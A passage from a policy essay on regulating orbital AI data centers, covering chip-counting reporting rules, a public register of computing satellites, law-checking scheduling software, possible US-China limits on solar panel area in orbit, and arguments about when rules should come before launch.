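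### Rules for operators, chips and functions

A simpler approach is to change the definitions in AI laws. A reporting rule could count all the AI chips a company controls, on the ground or in orbit, instead of those in a single data center. It would have to include leased chips and those held by subsidiaries, or a company could use these arrangements to stay below the reporting threshold. It should also apply to using chips, not just buying them. If SpaceX makes its own chips in the planned Terafab factory, a rule about sales would not cover them.

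In JURIST, Sharma calls a similar idea "functional neutrality", meaning rules based on what a system does rather than where it is. The principle is sound, and California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act already largely follow it. Sharma's two specific measures are harder to defend.

The first proposal is for the UN to declare certain orbital layers "International Data Commons", where no country or company could control critical computing alone. But this rule would depend on a satellite's location, which functional neutrality is supposed to avoid. It could also make enforcement harder. The state that registered a satellite can now order its operator to shut it down, whereas a shared regime might need several governments to agree first.

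The second measure would require every orbital computer to carry software that continuously proves the computer is obeying privacy law. Such software can record which program ran and where the data went, but it can't easily determine whether a patient gave valid consent or whether a company had a good enough reason to keep a file. Sharma proposes these measures because a privacy treaty for space would take decades to ratify, but a worldwide duty to install the software would also need a treaty. A single country could require a more limited version on its own satellites.

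### A public register of computing satellites

A public register could build on the fleet information that the Lowy Institute wants operators to publish. For AI governance, it would also need to list the owner, the operator and the electric power available to the chips.

Any state of registry could start a register of the computing hardware on its own satellites. The Registration Convention would not need amending, because it already lets states send the UN more information than it requires. In the United States, the Commerce Department's certificate could supply some of the details, since applicants have to describe each spacecraft's physical form and name the Americans responsible for it. But companies might mark their chip numbers as trade secrets, which the application allows.

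Power would be the most useful entry in a register of orbital data centers, because outsiders could check it against the size of the solar panels. Governments would probably leave out their military satellites, which are the ones other countries would be most suspicious of.

### Software that checks the law

An orbital data center may move a job from one satellite to another while it is running. Naser and colleagues propose that the scheduling software treat legal limits as seriously as speed or power. They present this as a direction for research and have not built it. A German hospital's job might work like this:

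1. The hospital attaches rules in a form that software can read, such as which operators may handle the data and which countries it may go to.
2. The scheduler rules out satellites that would break them and picks the best of the rest.
3. If that satellite enters Earth's shadow and runs short of power, the scheduler looks for another permitted one. If it finds none, the job waits.
4. Each move goes into a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

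This proposal goes further than Thummala and Falco's yes-or-no legal test because it repeats the check whenever the computing job moves and keeps a log for auditors. Operators could adopt it without a change in the law, and a regulator could later require the logs as a licence condition.

The scheduling software can only apply rules that are already clear. If lawyers disagree about whether sending data to orbit counts as an international transfer, the programmer has to guess. The operator also controls the scheduler, so a dishonest operator could bypass it to run a forbidden job.

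### What needs agreement with China

Shi and Christensen list five American plans totaling about 1.16 million satellites and two Chinese plans totaling 2,816. If SpaceX launched only 1% of its planned million, it would still have more than three times as many satellites as both Chinese plans combined.

The United States could therefore control most orbital computing by itself for some years, through launch licences, conditions on operators and a register. These measures would not cover Chinese chips launched on Chinese rockets. Mutual inspections of satellite factories would need China's consent. A strict limit on AI capability or total computing would, in practice, need it too, because American companies would resist a limit that did not apply to their Chinese rivals.

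An agreement would be easier to reach if it limited something each side could see. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers, which their satellites could count, and promised not to interfere with those satellites or hide the launchers. The United States and China could similarly cap the total area of solar panels in orbit and check it without sending inspectors. The cap would weaken as chips became more efficient, and either country could still build data centers on the ground. It would also restrict SpaceX far more than any Chinese company, so the United States would probably want limits on Chinese data centers on Earth in return.

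A smaller agreement that would not require either country to give up any computing could come first. The Lowy Institute proposes crisis channels between governments, cloud companies and satellite operators, so that nobody mistakes a broken satellite for an attack.

### The case against early rules

Companies argue that the United States would lose its lead if there were delays. Shi and Christensen report that applicants repeatedly ask the FCC to act "expeditiously", and that Blue Origin calls demand for AI computing "insatiable". NSDPI also argues that the United States will need modernised regulation to keep its advantage.

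A better argument is that nobody yet knows what the rules should contain. The Office of Space Commerce considers it impractical to write rules for activities that nobody has tried, and would rather learn from real applications. Experience with AI rules on the ground supports this, since the US government proposed a new definition of a reportable computing cluster within a year of the first. Detailed limits on link speeds or chip numbers in orbit could become outdated just as quickly.

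The claim of urgency is less convincing. Shi and Christensen point out that SpaceX told the FCC to hurry while warning investors about "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies". SpaceX is unsure when the project will work, so a few months of review would matter little.

Some rules also have to come before launch. Nobody can add a tamper-proof meter to a chip already in orbit, so a government that wants measurements from the hardware has to require the meter before the satellite leaves the factory. A mistake would last about five years, until the operator replaced the satellite. Rules about what operators report and whom they serve can wait longer, because operators can change both from the ground.
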